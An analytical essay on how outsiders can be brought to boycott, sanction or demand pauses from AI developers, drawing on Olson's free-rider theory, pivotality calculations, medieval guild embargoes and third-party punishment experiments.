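# Pauses, boycotts and sanctions against AI developers: how people with little at stake are brought to act

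## The problem of getting outsiders to act

Pauses, boycotts and sanctions are ways to pressure a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). Customers can stop paying it, employees can stop working for it, investors can sell their shares, governments can refuse it permission, and rival developers can hold back their own models if it does the same. Most of the people and states that could do these things have not been directly harmed by the company and would gain little if it changed its conduct, so it is hard to get them to act.

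In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the safety policy that California's SB 53 requires of the largest AI developers. The law lets each company decide what its policy says but requires the company to follow it. OpenAI wrote that it would assess each new model for four dangers, including loss of human control, and assign a risk tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that by mid-September the company had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations; OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. Even if the watchdog is right, it would be hard to name anyone the missing tiers have injured, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Yet OpenAI needs custom, labour, capital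 or permission from millions of people who have never heard of a risk tier.

In this section, the target is the AI developer whose conduct the participants want to change. An outsider is a person, organisation or state that the target has not directly harmed and that gains little if the action succeeds. A sanction is any penalty that private parties or states impose on the target for its conduct. A boycott is a coordinated refusal to buy from the target, work for it or deal with it. A pause is a temporary halt to the training or deployment of some class of AI models. Boycotters may demand a pause from the target, and a rival developer may also contribute by offering to pause its own work, at a loss to itself.

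Permission is the least familiar thing that outsiders can withhold. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure and move towards a stock-market listing. California consented by issuing a notice of non-objection with conditions. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site that grades the company's compliance, one condition required the controlling nonprofit to add a director who is not on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI met it about six weeks before the deadline.

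### Stake and leverage

A participant's stake is what it gains or loses if the target changes its conduct. The participant's leverage is what the target loses if the participant withdraws. The people who care most about a developer's behaviour may not have the most leverage over it, though stake and leverage are easily confused.

| Participant | Stake in the target's conduct | Leverage over the target |
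|---|---|---|
| Casual user of a chatbot | Small: a slightly safer product | Almost none alone: one subscription at most, often no payment at all |
| Senior researcher at the target | Mixed: better safety practice, but perhaps less valuable shares if the target slows down | Large: scarce skill, inside knowledge, a resignation that makes news |
| Holder of an index fund that owns the target's shares | Tiny, and spread over many companies | Almost none alone: another buyer takes the shares |
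| State whose firms make chip-making equipment | Small: it shares any gain in safety with every other state | Very large: fewer machines mean fewer new chips, for the target and its rivals alike |

Casual users are the largest of these groups. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* summarises a working paper on American card payments in which 2.9% of the sampled consumers paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI for an AI service in April 2026, most of them on entry-level plans. The sample leaves out free users and company accounts, so it does not measure how many people use chatbots, but it suggests that a typical individual could withhold very little money from these companies.

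A single researcher can matter far more. In autumn 2026 David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned and publicly explained why. His complaints concern the ordinary running of the company, and thezvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that he is not especially worried about human extinction. His departure deprived OpenAI of an experienced author and gave its critics a well-informed witness.

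An organiser wants participants with leverage, but they often have little reason of their own to join. People the target has harmed do have a reason, but there are seldom enough of them to make misconduct unprofitable. Customers' ordinary buying choices do not put enough pressure on developers either. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that buyers of complex AI systems will struggle to judge how safe they are, and that safety failures also hurt people who never bought anything, much as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians. A developer that loses no sales over such harm has too little incentive to prevent it.

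### Public goods and free riding

If a boycott succeeds and the target starts to keep its safety promises, everybody benefits, including customers who kept buying from it. Economists call such a result a public good. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined this as a good that cannot feasibly be withheld from the other members of a group once one member consumes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* also gives a feature identified earlier by the economist Paul Samuelson, that one person's enjoyment of the good takes nothing away from another's. Olson's argument needs only the impossibility of exclusion. Public goods encourage free riding, which means enjoying the result of a collective action without contributing to it.

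Olson argued that sharing an interest does not ensure that a group will act on it, because what the group would gain from acting is no guide to what any one member would gain from contributing. He was responding to a belief then common in political science, that groups act on shared interests as naturally as people act on private ones.

Suppose one million people could join a boycott, and each would value the target's change of conduct at $5 whether or not they joined. The boycott works if 100,000 people cancel, and cancelling costs each of them $20 in lost service and trouble. A successful boycott would benefit the group as a whole, because the million people would gain $5 million in total and the 100,000 who cancelled would give up $2 million. But each person who cancels gives up $20 for a change worth $5 to her, and she would have received that $5 benefit anyway if enough others had cancelled.

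In Olson's general form of the condition, a member of a group will supply a good alone if F × V is greater than C, where V is the good's value to the whole group, C is the total cost of supplying it, and F is the fraction of V that the member receives. Equivalently, F must be greater than C/V. In the example C/V is 0.4, so a person would need to receive more than 40% of the entire benefit to gain from financing the whole boycott herself, but each person's share is one millionth.

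Large groups whose members each have little at stake are the least likely to act. As a group grows, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and so has less reason to act. It also becomes less likely that a few members would gain enough to provide the benefit for everyone. Organising gets harder too, since more people have to find one another and agree on who does what. Olson concluded that a very large group will normally obtain none of a collective good through voluntary action, however much its members would gain in total.

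Small groups are more likely to act. If one member's share of the benefit is big enough, that member may do all the work and let the others ride free, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. In a medium-sized group, nobody gains enough to act alone, but everyone notices when somebody fails to contribute, so the members may be able to bargain for joint action. A few leading AI developers, or a few states that make chip equipment, form such a group. The users of a chatbot form what Olson called a latent group, in which no one is affected enough to respond when one member fails to contribute.

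A latent group can still act if its organisers have selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards for those who contribute or punishments for those who do not. Early trade unions sold their members cheap insurance, and governments collect taxes by force. A consumer boycott has trouble using either kind of incentive, because its organisers usually cannot tell who has cancelled and have little to give the people who did.

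### The chance of being pivotal

Olson allowed that a person does have reason to contribute when her single contribution settles whether the group gets the good. This could happen in a boycott with a participation threshold, which is the number of participants that success requires. If the threshold is 100,000, the 100,000th person to cancel turns failure into success. A participant whose choice decides the outcome in this way is pivotal. How much reason this gives a person to join depends on how likely she is to be pivotal.

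Suppose that, in the same boycott, each of the million people joins independently with probability 0.1. One of them, Anna, is deciding whether to cancel. Her choice matters only if exactly 99,999 of the other 999,999 people join, because with fewer the boycott fails even if she joins, and with more it succeeds without her.

The number of others who join follows a binomial distribution, the pattern that governs repeated tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is almost exactly 100,000, and its standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9, which is 300. For a distribution of this shape the chance of hitting one particular number close to the mean is about 1 divided by the standard deviation times √(2π):

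1 / (300 × 2.507) ≈ 1/752

So Anna has about a 1 in 750 chance of being pivotal. Success is worth $5 to her, so her expected return from participating is about two thirds of a cent. Participating costs her $20, roughly 3,000 times as much.

Those are the best odds Anna can have, because the expected turnout in the example equals the threshold. If the joining probability is 0.09 instead of 0.1, the expected turnout falls to 90,000, with a standard deviation of about 286. The threshold is then 35 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that Anna is pivotal is less than one in 10^250. If the probability is 0.11, her chance is again close to zero, this time because the boycott is almost certain to succeed without her.

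In practice, people do not know the joining probability precisely. If Anna thinks any value between 5% and 15% is equally likely, she should regard every turnout from about 50,000 to 150,000 as roughly equally likely, and her chance of being pivotal is about one in 100,000. Her expected return drops to 0.005 cents. The result is much the same if there is no threshold and the target improves a little with each lost customer. If 100,000 cancellations bring the full improvement in equal steps, hers is again worth a hundred-thousandth of $5.

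This calculation depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people decide independently. They may not, since some join because they see others joining, and this can change turnout greatly and quickly. The second is that Anna cares only about her own $5. If she also cares about the $5 that would go to each of the million people, then even a one in 100,000 chance of making the difference makes her action worth $50, and she should cancel. This is why moral motives matter so much to any boycott by outsiders.

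Olson thought altruism usually too rare to matter where economic aims are concerned, and he conceded that his theory is not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups. A boycott on behalf of strangers is closer to philanthropy than to a trade association's lobbying, so the theory may fit it less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that plenty of large-scale collective action does take place, and offers three possible reasons: somebody has changed the participants' incentives, they act from motives other than self-interest, or they misjudge their own interests. The pivotality calculation is best read as a baseline, showing that turnout would be close to zero if people thought only of themselves and calculated correctly.

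People's willingness to act also depends on how much they must give up. Olson suggested that people disregard sacrifices below a certain size, which would explain why many who vote for a party never give it money. He borrowed an illustration from Samuel Johnson, who thought that the English of his day would have voted the exiled Stuart kings back but would not have paid twenty shillings to restore them. Similarly, people may sign a petition against a developer but be unwilling to give up a useful tool. Organisers' counts can combine those who make the sacrifice with those who don't. The 2.5 million supporters that the QuitGPT campaign claimed included people who had only shared news of the boycott, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

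### When everyone is at risk

Many critics of AI developers would reject the premise that outsiders have little at stake. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, called for a public boycott, arguing that the leading laboratories are doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent. He does not worry much about extinction, but he quotes Evan Hubinger, an employee of the developer Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. If that is even roughly right, nobody is really an outsider, and $5 seems far too low an estimate of anyone's stake.

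Even people with a large stake have an incentive to free ride if everybody shares that stake. National defence is the standard example. An invasion could seriously harm every citizen, and patriotism is a stronger motive than most campaigns can call on, yet Olson pointed out that no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions. He similarly remarked that a great many people would benefit from peace, but they have no lobby as effective as those of the narrower groups that sometimes stand to gain from a war.

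Now suppose Anna has more at stake: she believes she has a 10% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe and values her survival at $10 million. A successful boycott of this one target may lower that risk very little while rival developers carry on building. If success cuts the risk from 10% to 9.99%, it is worth $1,000 to her. Her chance of being pivotal is at most one in 750, so taking part is worth at most $1.33 to her, well below the $20 it costs. It is worth even less if she gives less weight to harm that is years away.

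The objection still has some force at the other end of the range. If Anna believes that the boycott would reduce the risk by a full percentage point, success is worth $100,000 to her, and with a one in 750 chance of deciding the outcome, she should join on purely selfish grounds. But she has to believe both that this one boycott would reduce the risk that much and that its outcome will be very close. With a more realistic chance of one in 100,000, her expected return falls back to $1, and success would have to be worth $2 million to her to justify joining on selfish grounds.

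Public opinion fits this picture reasonably well. Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?* cites a Pew Research Center survey of August 2026 in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Cyrus Beschloss, the head of a data company, complained that people who say they oppose AI use it anyway. Some of the Reddit users who answered him agreed that they did. One regularly uses three AI tools and would welcome their destruction, and another would abolish language models if given the power. A few forum comments can't show what the wider public thinks, but these are consistent, because a person can want everyone to give the tools up and still see no point in being the only one to do so.

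## Why the people harmed cannot deter a developer alone

Suppose everyone a developer has harmed stops paying it, despite the temptation to free ride. Whether this deters the developer depends on how its losses compare with what it gained from the conduct that harmed them.

### The deterrence condition

A target that cares only about money will refrain from a breach if the loss it expects is larger than the gain:

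p × s × V × (1 − L) > G

G is the target's gain from the breach, p is the chance that people notice it, s is the share of customers who then withdraw, and V is the target's annual profit from all its customers. L is leakage, the fraction of a sanction's effect that is lost because others supply, buy from or fund the target instead. If a developer loses a hundred subscribers but sells the computing time they would have used to someone else at half the profit, leakage is one half.

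Suppose a developer's customers are worth 1,000 a year to it, and it gains 100 from a breach that harms 2% of them. Assume also that all customers spend the same, everyone notices the breach, the developer recovers none of the lost business and the boycott lasts a year. If only the harmed customers leave, the developer loses 20 and is still 80 better off. The breach becomes unprofitable only if more than 10% of customers leave. The harmed customers make up only 2%, so about 8% of the unharmed customers must also join the boycott.

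If half the effect is lost, 20% of customers must withdraw, including about 18% of outsiders. If the breach also has a 50% chance of going unnoticed, the figures rise to 40% and about 39%. Some breaches are hard to notice. The Midas Project could spot OpenAI's missing risk tiers because the company had said it would assign them, but people outside a developer cannot easily tell if it ran a safety test carelessly.

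Victims who leave permanently cost the target more than those who return. If their absence costs it 20 a year, a single gain of 100 is cancelled out after five years. But many breaches pay repeatedly, since a developer that cuts its safety testing saves money on every model it releases. If the target gains 100 and loses 20 each year, its losses never offset its gains.

### A ruler tempted to cheat

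Medieval merchants had a similar problem. A ruler who wanted foreign traders to visit his city would promise to protect them, but once they arrived he could rob them or save money by leaving them unprotected. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds arose to make such promises believable. These guilds supervised a town's merchants abroad and coordinated their response when a ruler mistreated them. Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model in full.

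In the model, x merchants visit the city each year and their trade has a total value of f(x), which rises with x until it peaks at x*, the efficient volume of trade. For each unit of value, the city collects a tax of τ and spends c on protection, so it keeps (τ − c)f(x). If it leaves a fraction ε of the merchants unprotected, it saves εcf(x) that year.

Suppose first that merchants who have been cheated never return, and that nobody else reacts. The city's net gain from cheating a very small group, per unit of ε, is then

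cf(x*) − γ(τ − c)x*f′(x*)

where γ is the weight that the city gives to all future years relative to the present one, and f′ is the slope of f. At the peak the slope is zero, so the second term vanishes and the city gains by cheating. This holds however patient the ruler is. When trade is at its most valuable, a few merchants more or fewer make almost no difference to the total, so the threat of a few to stay away is worth almost nothing.

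The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the efficient number of merchants is 1,000, and x merchants produce trade worth f(x) = 1,000 × [1 − (1 − x/1,000)²] a year, so 1,000 merchants produce trade worth 1,000. The city taxes trade at 10%, spends 5% on protection, and gives the future nine times the weight of the present year. Cheating 20 merchants saves the city 1. The remaining 980 still produce trade worth 999.6, so the city loses 0.02 a year in net tax, which it values at 0.18 in total.

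Word of mouth can deter the city from cheating many merchants, but not from cheating a few. If five merchants leave for every one cheated, cheating 20 costs the city 4.5 and is no longer profitable. But cheating one merchant saves the city 0.05, while losing five merchants' trade costs it only about 0.01.

If all the merchants leave, the city loses its entire net revenue of 50 a year, worth 450 to it over the future. This threat can deter the ruler even if the guild overlooks most abuses. The model assumes that the chance of an embargo is at least as large as the share of merchants cheated, so when the city cheats 20 of the 1,000, it saves 1 but has an expected loss of at least 9 (2% of 450). In general, the threat of a complete embargo works if c is no greater than γ(τ − c). The ruler must weigh what he saves by cheating a merchant against the average merchant's future worth, which is large,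 instead of that of the last merchant to arrive. For this threat to exist, the 980 unharmed merchants must also stay away.

The claim that victims alone can never deter the ruler at the efficient volume of trade depends on how much the ruler saves by cheating. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, point out that the ruler in the model saves the average cost of protection for each merchant cheated. If the ruler saved only the extra cost of protecting the last few merchants, victims acting alone could deter cheating under the same condition as a guild could. The original result holds again if the ruler gains by seizing goods. The deterrence condition is a safer basis for the argument about AI developers, because the victims fell far short of meeting it even when each customer's withdrawal was counted at its full average value.

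### Why a guild must punish its own members

An embargo tempts merchants to break it. As trade shrinks, each merchant who still comes becomes more valuable to the city's ruler, who can offer him low taxes and has good reason to keep that promise, because losing him would now hurt. Mistreating some merchants therefore makes the ruler's promises to the others more believable.

With the invented numbers above, up to about 941 of the 1,000 merchants could safely trade during an embargo, relying only on their own threats never to return if the city cheated them. If that many did, the city would lose about 1.6 over the whole future from the embargo, less than the 2.5 it would save by cheating 50 merchants.

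In theory an embargo can hold even if a guild doesn't punish members who break it. Merchants will stay away if they expect the city to cheat anyone who breaks the embargo, and the city has nothing to lose by cheating those who come if it expects no more trade whatever it does. Greif finds this implausible because a city desperate for trade would welcome embargo breakers. He concludes that a guild may need the power to punish its members as well as to announce an embargo.

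Guilds could get this power from their privileges at home. A guild often controlled retail trade in its town or was exempt from tolls, and a member it expelled lost these benefits. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant who defied a ban could not sell, lodge or eat with the others, and anyone who dealt with him was fined. During a Genoese embargo on the Persian city of Tabriz, the father of a merchant who had passed through Tabriz had to justify the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted the son because he had fallen ill and was carrying no merchandise. The organisers of an AI boycott rarely have privileges to take away, and how they might keep participants from dropping out over many months is a separate problem.

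### The medieval embargoes

Greif supports the model with examples of embargoes from across Europe and the Middle East. Several involve the German Hansa, an association of northern German and Baltic trading towns.

| Embargo | Grievance | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicily, about 1050 | The ruler charged Jewish traders a 10% tariff instead of 5% | The Maghribi traders, who sent their goods to Tunisia | He removed the extra tariff after a year |
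| Bruges, 1280–82 | Abuse of foreign merchants | German merchants and most other foreign traders | A new agreement, which Bruges then ignored for the Germans |
| Norway, 1284 | Norwegians plundered a German ship | German towns, but not Bremen | Famine, after which the Norwegians made amends |
| Bruges, 1307–09 | Bruges broke its agreements with the Germans | German merchants only | Bruges kept the new agreements, and trade grew for about 50 years |
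| Tabriz, 1340–44 | The ruler seized Genoese goods | Genoese merchants | The ruler promised compensation, but merchants who returned were robbed and killed |
| Bruges, 1358–60 | Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for war damage | The Hansa towns, including Cologne | A settlement with detailed terms |

The contrast between the embargoes of 1280 and 1307 matters most to Greif's argument. After the 1280 embargo, Bruges respected the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, whose local office had no authority over merchants back home. In 1284 the German towns expelled Bremen for refusing to join an embargo on Norway. Greif thinks the towns learned then to discipline one another, which would explain why the Germans succeeded alone in 1307.

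von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, doubt that expulsion did this work. Bremen's merchants had connections of their own in Scandinavia, Flanders and England, and they traded outside the Hansa for 74 years before asking to return. No other town was ever expelled for refusing to join an embargo. In 1388, when the Hansa imposed another embargo on Flanders, the Prussian towns stayed out because they had no direct stake in the dispute. They obtained special terms and kept trading, and the Hansa did not expel them. After four years of negotiation it gave up many of its demands, although it did secure 11,100 Flemish pounds in compensation.

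von der Fehr and Harbord argue that such demands for compensation held embargoes together without punishment. If a city can end an embargo by paying its victims, it can look forward to trading with the whole guild again. The goodwill of a few embargo breakers is worth little by comparison, so the city may as well cheat them and then settle. Merchants foresee this and stay away in their own interest, even though most of them will receive none of the money. Bruges did pay compensation repeatedly between 1360 and 1498, but the way cities treated embargo breakers fits the theory badly. Flanders rewarded the Prussian towns in 1388, and Bruges had courted Cologne with trade privileges thirty years earlier.

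Embargoes could also leak through merchants over whom a guild had no authority. *Social Capital and Collusion* (Dessi and Ogilvie, 2003) notes that most major trading centres hosted at least half a dozen foreign guilds, which were usually competitors. When Pisa's merchants placed an embargo on Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading. When Venice boycotted Alexandria and Beirut, merchants from smaller trading nations took over the business. Even the 1358 embargo suffered from smuggling, some of it by merchants from Hansa towns.

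That embargo still succeeded, perhaps because of the goods involved. Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders* attributes the Flemish surrender to the towns' unity and a growing shortage of grain, especially in Bruges. The German towns also withheld grain from Norway in 1284, and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Dessi and Ogilvie accept that a partial embargo by a large enough group could have some effect, particularly if the group controlled local goods with no close substitute. Moderate leakage is easier to tolerate when the target urgently needs the withheld goods.

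Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, rejects the larger claim that guilds made trade safe. She argues that public authorities provided the security, and that the most successful trading centres offered it to all merchants. In 1148, the ruler of Champagne declared that he would not tolerate attacks on merchants travelling to his fairs, because such attacks would ruin the fairs. Guilds obtained guarantees only for their own members, and sometimes attacked their rivals. In 1162, about a thousand Pisans attacked the Genoese merchants in Constantinople. If she is right, the embargoes are evidence that organised groups could extract concessions for themselves, but much weaker evidence that people will make sacrifices for strangers.

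### How far the model fits an AI developer

AI developers can do several of the things that tempted medieval rulers. They can harm a small group while treating everyone else well, and offer discounts to customers thinking of leaving. They can also dispute whether they have broken a promise, as OpenAI does over its risk tiers. Medieval merchants had the same trouble with vague agreements, and in 1360 the Hansa had its privileges in Bruges written out in enough detail to prevent one-sided interpretations.

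But a guild member whom the ruler had not yet robbed still had a lot at stake, because he might be the next victim and he needed the ruler's protection whenever he visited. The Prussian towns of 1388 were more like a typical chatbot user, and they kept trading. Merchants who broke an embargo also risked losing their goods when they entered the city, whereas someone who breaks a chatbot boycott risks perhaps a month's subscription. The developer has no reason to cheat her, so she doesn't have the fear that might have kept medieval merchants from breaking an embargo.

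Investors are another source of leakage. The city in the model depends on the taxes it collects, but a developer can also draw on money from investors who expect it to be profitable later. In the earlier example, if investors replace 80% of the income lost to a boycott, half of all customers must withdraw to deter the developer, including about 49% of outsiders. Investors may replace less of it if they expect the customers to stay away for good, since their return depends on later sales. A boycott that everyone expects to end in a few weeks is therefore much easier for a developer to survive.

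Competition between developers also complicates a boycott. Greif largely leaves out competition between trading cities, because merchants from one region could seldom move their business permanently unless merchants from elsewhere moved too. A chatbot user can switch to a rival on her own, which makes it easier for her to join a boycott, just as being able to sell in Tunisia made it easier for traders to leave Sicily. But her money then goes to a rival that may be no more careful than the target, and if the target falls behind, it may cut its safety testing further to catch up. Businesses that use AI face a problem like the Venetians' at Alexandria, because a company that gives up the best model may lose work to a competitor that keeps it.

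The model fails most completely if the target cares more about being first than about revenue. A complete embargo could always deter a medieval ruler who was patient enough, because trade was all he stood to gain. Suppose a breach saves a developer 100 and lets it release a powerful AI model before its rivals, which it values at 1,500. The total gain is 1,600, while losing every customer for a year costs 1,000. Even a boycott by every customer would not deter the developer, so outsiders would have to withhold something it needs to get there first, such as skilled labour, chips or legal permission.

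## What moves outsiders to punish

To deter a developer, a boycott may need thousands of people whom the developer has not harmed, and each of them must give something up. People sometimes make such sacrifices to penalise someone who has wronged another person, which economists and psychologists call third-party punishment. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games played for small sums of money. When a game is anonymous and played only once, it largely rules out the hope of later gain as a motive for punishing a stranger, which is hard to do in everyday life.

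### The third-party punishment game

*Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) introduced games that many later researchers have adapted. In the simplest one, a player called the dictator receives 100 points, worth 30 Swiss francs, and can give up to 50 of them to a recipient who has no points and no say. An observer with 50 points then decides whether to spend any on punishing the dictator, who loses three points for each one she spends. The players never learn who the others are and they play only once, so an observer who cared only about money would spend nothing.

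Sixty-six students in Zurich took part, 22 of them as observers. Before learning what the dictator had done, each observer stated how she would respond to every amount he might give. About 60% were willing to pay to punish a dictator who gave less than half, and they spent more the less he gave. Observers spent an average of 14 points punishing a dictator who gave nothing, which took 42 points from him. He had kept 50 points more than a dictator who shared equally, so he still finished 8 points ahead.

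The dictators knew that an observer could punish them, yet they gave only 24.5 points on average. Dictators typically give about 20% of the money when nobody can punish them, so the threat from one observer seems to have made little difference.

Fehr and Fischbacher also added an observer to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both end up better off if they both cooperate. Each player could keep 10 points or hand them to the other, who would receive 30. Of the 24 observers, 11 paid to punish a player who kept his points when his partner had handed them over. Only 5 paid to punish when both players had kept their points.

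In two further experiments, Fehr and Fischbacher compared punishment by outsiders with punishment by victims. Players could punish the person who had wronged them in one condition and a wrongdoer from another group in the other. They could not trade favours by punishing each other's wrongdoers.

| Wrongdoing | Gain to the wrongdoer | Average loss if the victim can punish | Average loss if one outsider can punish |
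|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator gives 10 points less, when already giving no more than half | 10 points | 13.6 points | 6.2 points |
| A player defects in the prisoner's dilemma | 10 points | 25.2 points | 9.3 points, if his partner cooperated |

Wrongdoers therefore came out ahead when only one outsider could punish them, but not when the victim could. In the prisoner's dilemma this was mainly because outsiders spent less on punishment. About 59% of outsiders punished a defector who had exploited a cooperator, not far below the 67% of players who punished their own defecting partners, but outsiders spent an average of 3.1 points, compared with 8.4 for players. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that enforcing the norm would take more than one outsider, and they thought that more than one is usually available in real life.

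The victims in these games could punish more easily than the victims of an AI developer can. Each faced a single wrongdoer about as powerful as she was, and could take three points from him for every one she spent. A developer's victims have so little leverage that their anger can't compensate for it.

Swiss students aren't the only people willing to punish on a stranger's behalf. Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes experiments in which Joseph Henrich and colleagues had 1,762 people from 15 societies play similar games for real money. Anonymous players from Kenya to Papua New Guinea gave up some of their own winnings to punish unfairness, though their willingness varied between societies.

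### Distance from the wrongdoer and from the victim

An outsider can be socially close to the wrongdoer, the victim, both or neither. In *Strengths of social ties modulate brain computations for third-party punishment*, Tang, Qu and colleagues (2023) varied the outsider's distance from the wrongdoer and kept the victim a stranger. They scanned the brains of about 30 people who watched players in an economic game, called dictators, propose splits of 90 to 10, 85 to 15 or 80 to 20. The social distance between participant and dictator ranged from 1 (very close) to 100. Participants punished distant dictators more severely than close ones for the same split.

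The scans also showed more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula when the split was more unequal. These regions respond similarly when people are treated unfairly themselves. Tang and colleagues infer that the activity reflects a dislike of inequality, since the observers had nothing to retaliate for. But the insula and nearby regions also respond to other people's pain and even to rewards, so the scans are weaker evidence about motives than what the participants did with their money.

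Distance from the victim has the opposite effect. Researchers ran the dictator game with two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. A dictator divided 10 kina, the local currency, and an observer with 5 kina could spend up to 2 of them on punishment, again at a rate of three to one. The researchers varied the clan of each of the three players. Observers protected victims who belonged to their own clan much more than victims who belonged to the other, whichever clan the dictator came from. Dictators also expected leniency when the observer was from their own clan, and they behaved unfairly more often in those cases.

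Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, suggest that outsiders punish partly out of fear. In four experiments, 512 Chinese students imagined that the wrongdoer was a friend or a stranger. They punished friends less than strangers, but they punished a friend more for cheating another friend than for cheating a stranger. Students reported feeling more threatened when they had the same relationship to the wrongdoer as the victim did, perhaps because they could be cheated next, and this feeling statistically accounted for some of the extra punishment. Because the friendships were imaginary, the results may reflect how people think they should react more than what they would do.

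Unlike the medieval merchants, most chatbot users have little reason to fear being the next victims. The finding suggests that one way to recruit them is to show that the developer would treat any customer as it treated its victims.

Most people have little connection to either an AI developer or anyone it might harm. Their distance from the developer should make them more willing to punish it, but their distance from the potential victims should make them less willing. No experiment described here shows which effect would be larger for a company. The developer's own staff differ from most people because they would have to punish their colleagues.

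### Why they pay

One explanation is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. The theory usually assumes that people compare others' earnings with their own. An observer with 50 points who faces a dictator with 100 may simply resent having less. If so, the game measures envy as much as concern for the recipient, and we could learn little from it about whether comfortable people will act for strangers.

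Envy can't fully explain why outsiders punish. When both players defected in Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, each had 25 points and the observer had 40, yet about a fifth of observers still spent points to reduce the players' totals. A later experiment, designed to test something else, gives stronger evidence.

Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014), in *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, tested whether people punish behaviour because it is unusual. They recruited 1,050 Americans online. In each group, four players could cooperate by investing a token publicly, which paid each of the four $0.20, or defect by investing it privately, which paid only the investor $0.30. A fifth player, the observer, received $1.05 and could spend $0.05 to take $0.15 from as many of the four as she liked. Some observers saw one defector and three cooperators, and others saw three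 defectors and one cooperator.

The observers punished 36% of defectors in both conditions, and at most 2% of cooperators. No defector earned more than $0.90, so the observers who punished were already richer than the people they punished. They may still have disliked the inequality between the players, the form of inequity aversion that Tang and colleagues build into their model.

Bone and colleagues' result counts against the idea that observers enforce norms, if a norm is whatever most people do. But the researchers accept that observers may have applied a standard of fair play from ordinary life. They also suggest that earlier experimenters found milder punishment of common wrongdoing because punishing many people usually costs more than punishing one.

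Cost explains Fehr and Fischbacher's results less easily, because in one of their experiments each outsider could punish only one player. Outsiders still spent less than half as much on punishing a defector if the defector's partner had defected too (1.4 points against 3.1). This is consistent with Bone and colleagues' finding if outsiders respond to whether somebody who behaved well has lost out. Every group in Bone and colleagues' experiment contained at least one cooperator whom the defectors had exploited, while a pair of defectors has no such victim.

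Punishers may also differ in whether they want to teach the wrongdoer a lesson or just to see him suffer. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports an experiment that separated these motives. One player entrusted money to another, who could return some of it, and an observer could punish the second player for returning too little. In one condition, the punishment was hidden from that player, so it could not teach him anything. Observers still punished unfair players more than fair ones. They punished more often and spent more when the wrongdoer would know about it, so both motives seem to influence punishment.

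Spite is another possible motive, though it fits the behaviour of outsiders less well. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* describes a study in which some of the people who gave up money to reject unfair offers were selfish when they had money to divide. But those people were rejecting offers made to them. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, no observer singled out a cooperator for punishment.

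### Punishment and reputation

People who punish on behalf of others may themselves benefit. The review *Punishment* describes theoretical work in which these third-party punishers do, because their future partners know of their reputation. Someone who makes a sacrifice to punish a cheat gives others a reason to think she doesn't cheat herself. On this account, an outsider's stake is her reputation among friends and colleagues, which she can improve even if the target never changes.

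Some evidence supports both halves of the account. *The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which outsiders who punished selfishness later cooperated more than those who had not, so the signal appears to be accurate. Observers also seem to value it. *Why we don’t always punish* reports an experiment in which participants choosing a partner from among people who had punished preferred outsiders to victims. Victims did better when they didn't punish, perhaps because punishment by a victim looks like revenge.

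Reputation is a weaker explanation for why people punish in anonymous games, where no future partner will hear of it. Habit is a possible reason, since people who usually have an audience may behave as though they had one in the laboratory too. Either way, an organiser can use people's desire for a good reputation by encouraging customers to announce that they have cancelled a subscription, since otherwise nobody would know and they would gain no credit.

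An outsider can get the same credit for announcing a cancellation that never took place as for a real one. *Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024) argues that the distance between people online encourages this sort of display. It also suggests that liking or sharing a post can leave people feeling that they have done their part.

### Reluctant punishers

Laboratory games may exaggerate how much people want to punish, because the observer is given money and can do little with it except punish. *Self-serving reward and punishment* (Chen, Lian and Zheng, 2023) reviews experiments that offered other choices. Fewer observers paid to punish when they could instead compensate the victim or withhold help from the wrongdoer. The review also cites Kriss and colleagues, who found that many observers were secretly reluctant to punish and avoided the chance when they could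 hide their reluctance.

Chen, Lian and Zheng ran an experiment in which punishing a selfish player either cost the observer money or earned her money. In one version, she gave up one token for every three she took from the player. In the other, she gained one token for every three she took. Observers punished selfish players lightly when it cost them money and harshly when it earned them money.

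Participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment also imposed about a quarter less punishment when they had to pay for it than when it was free. The sums were small, so the drop might be larger if punishing were more expensive.

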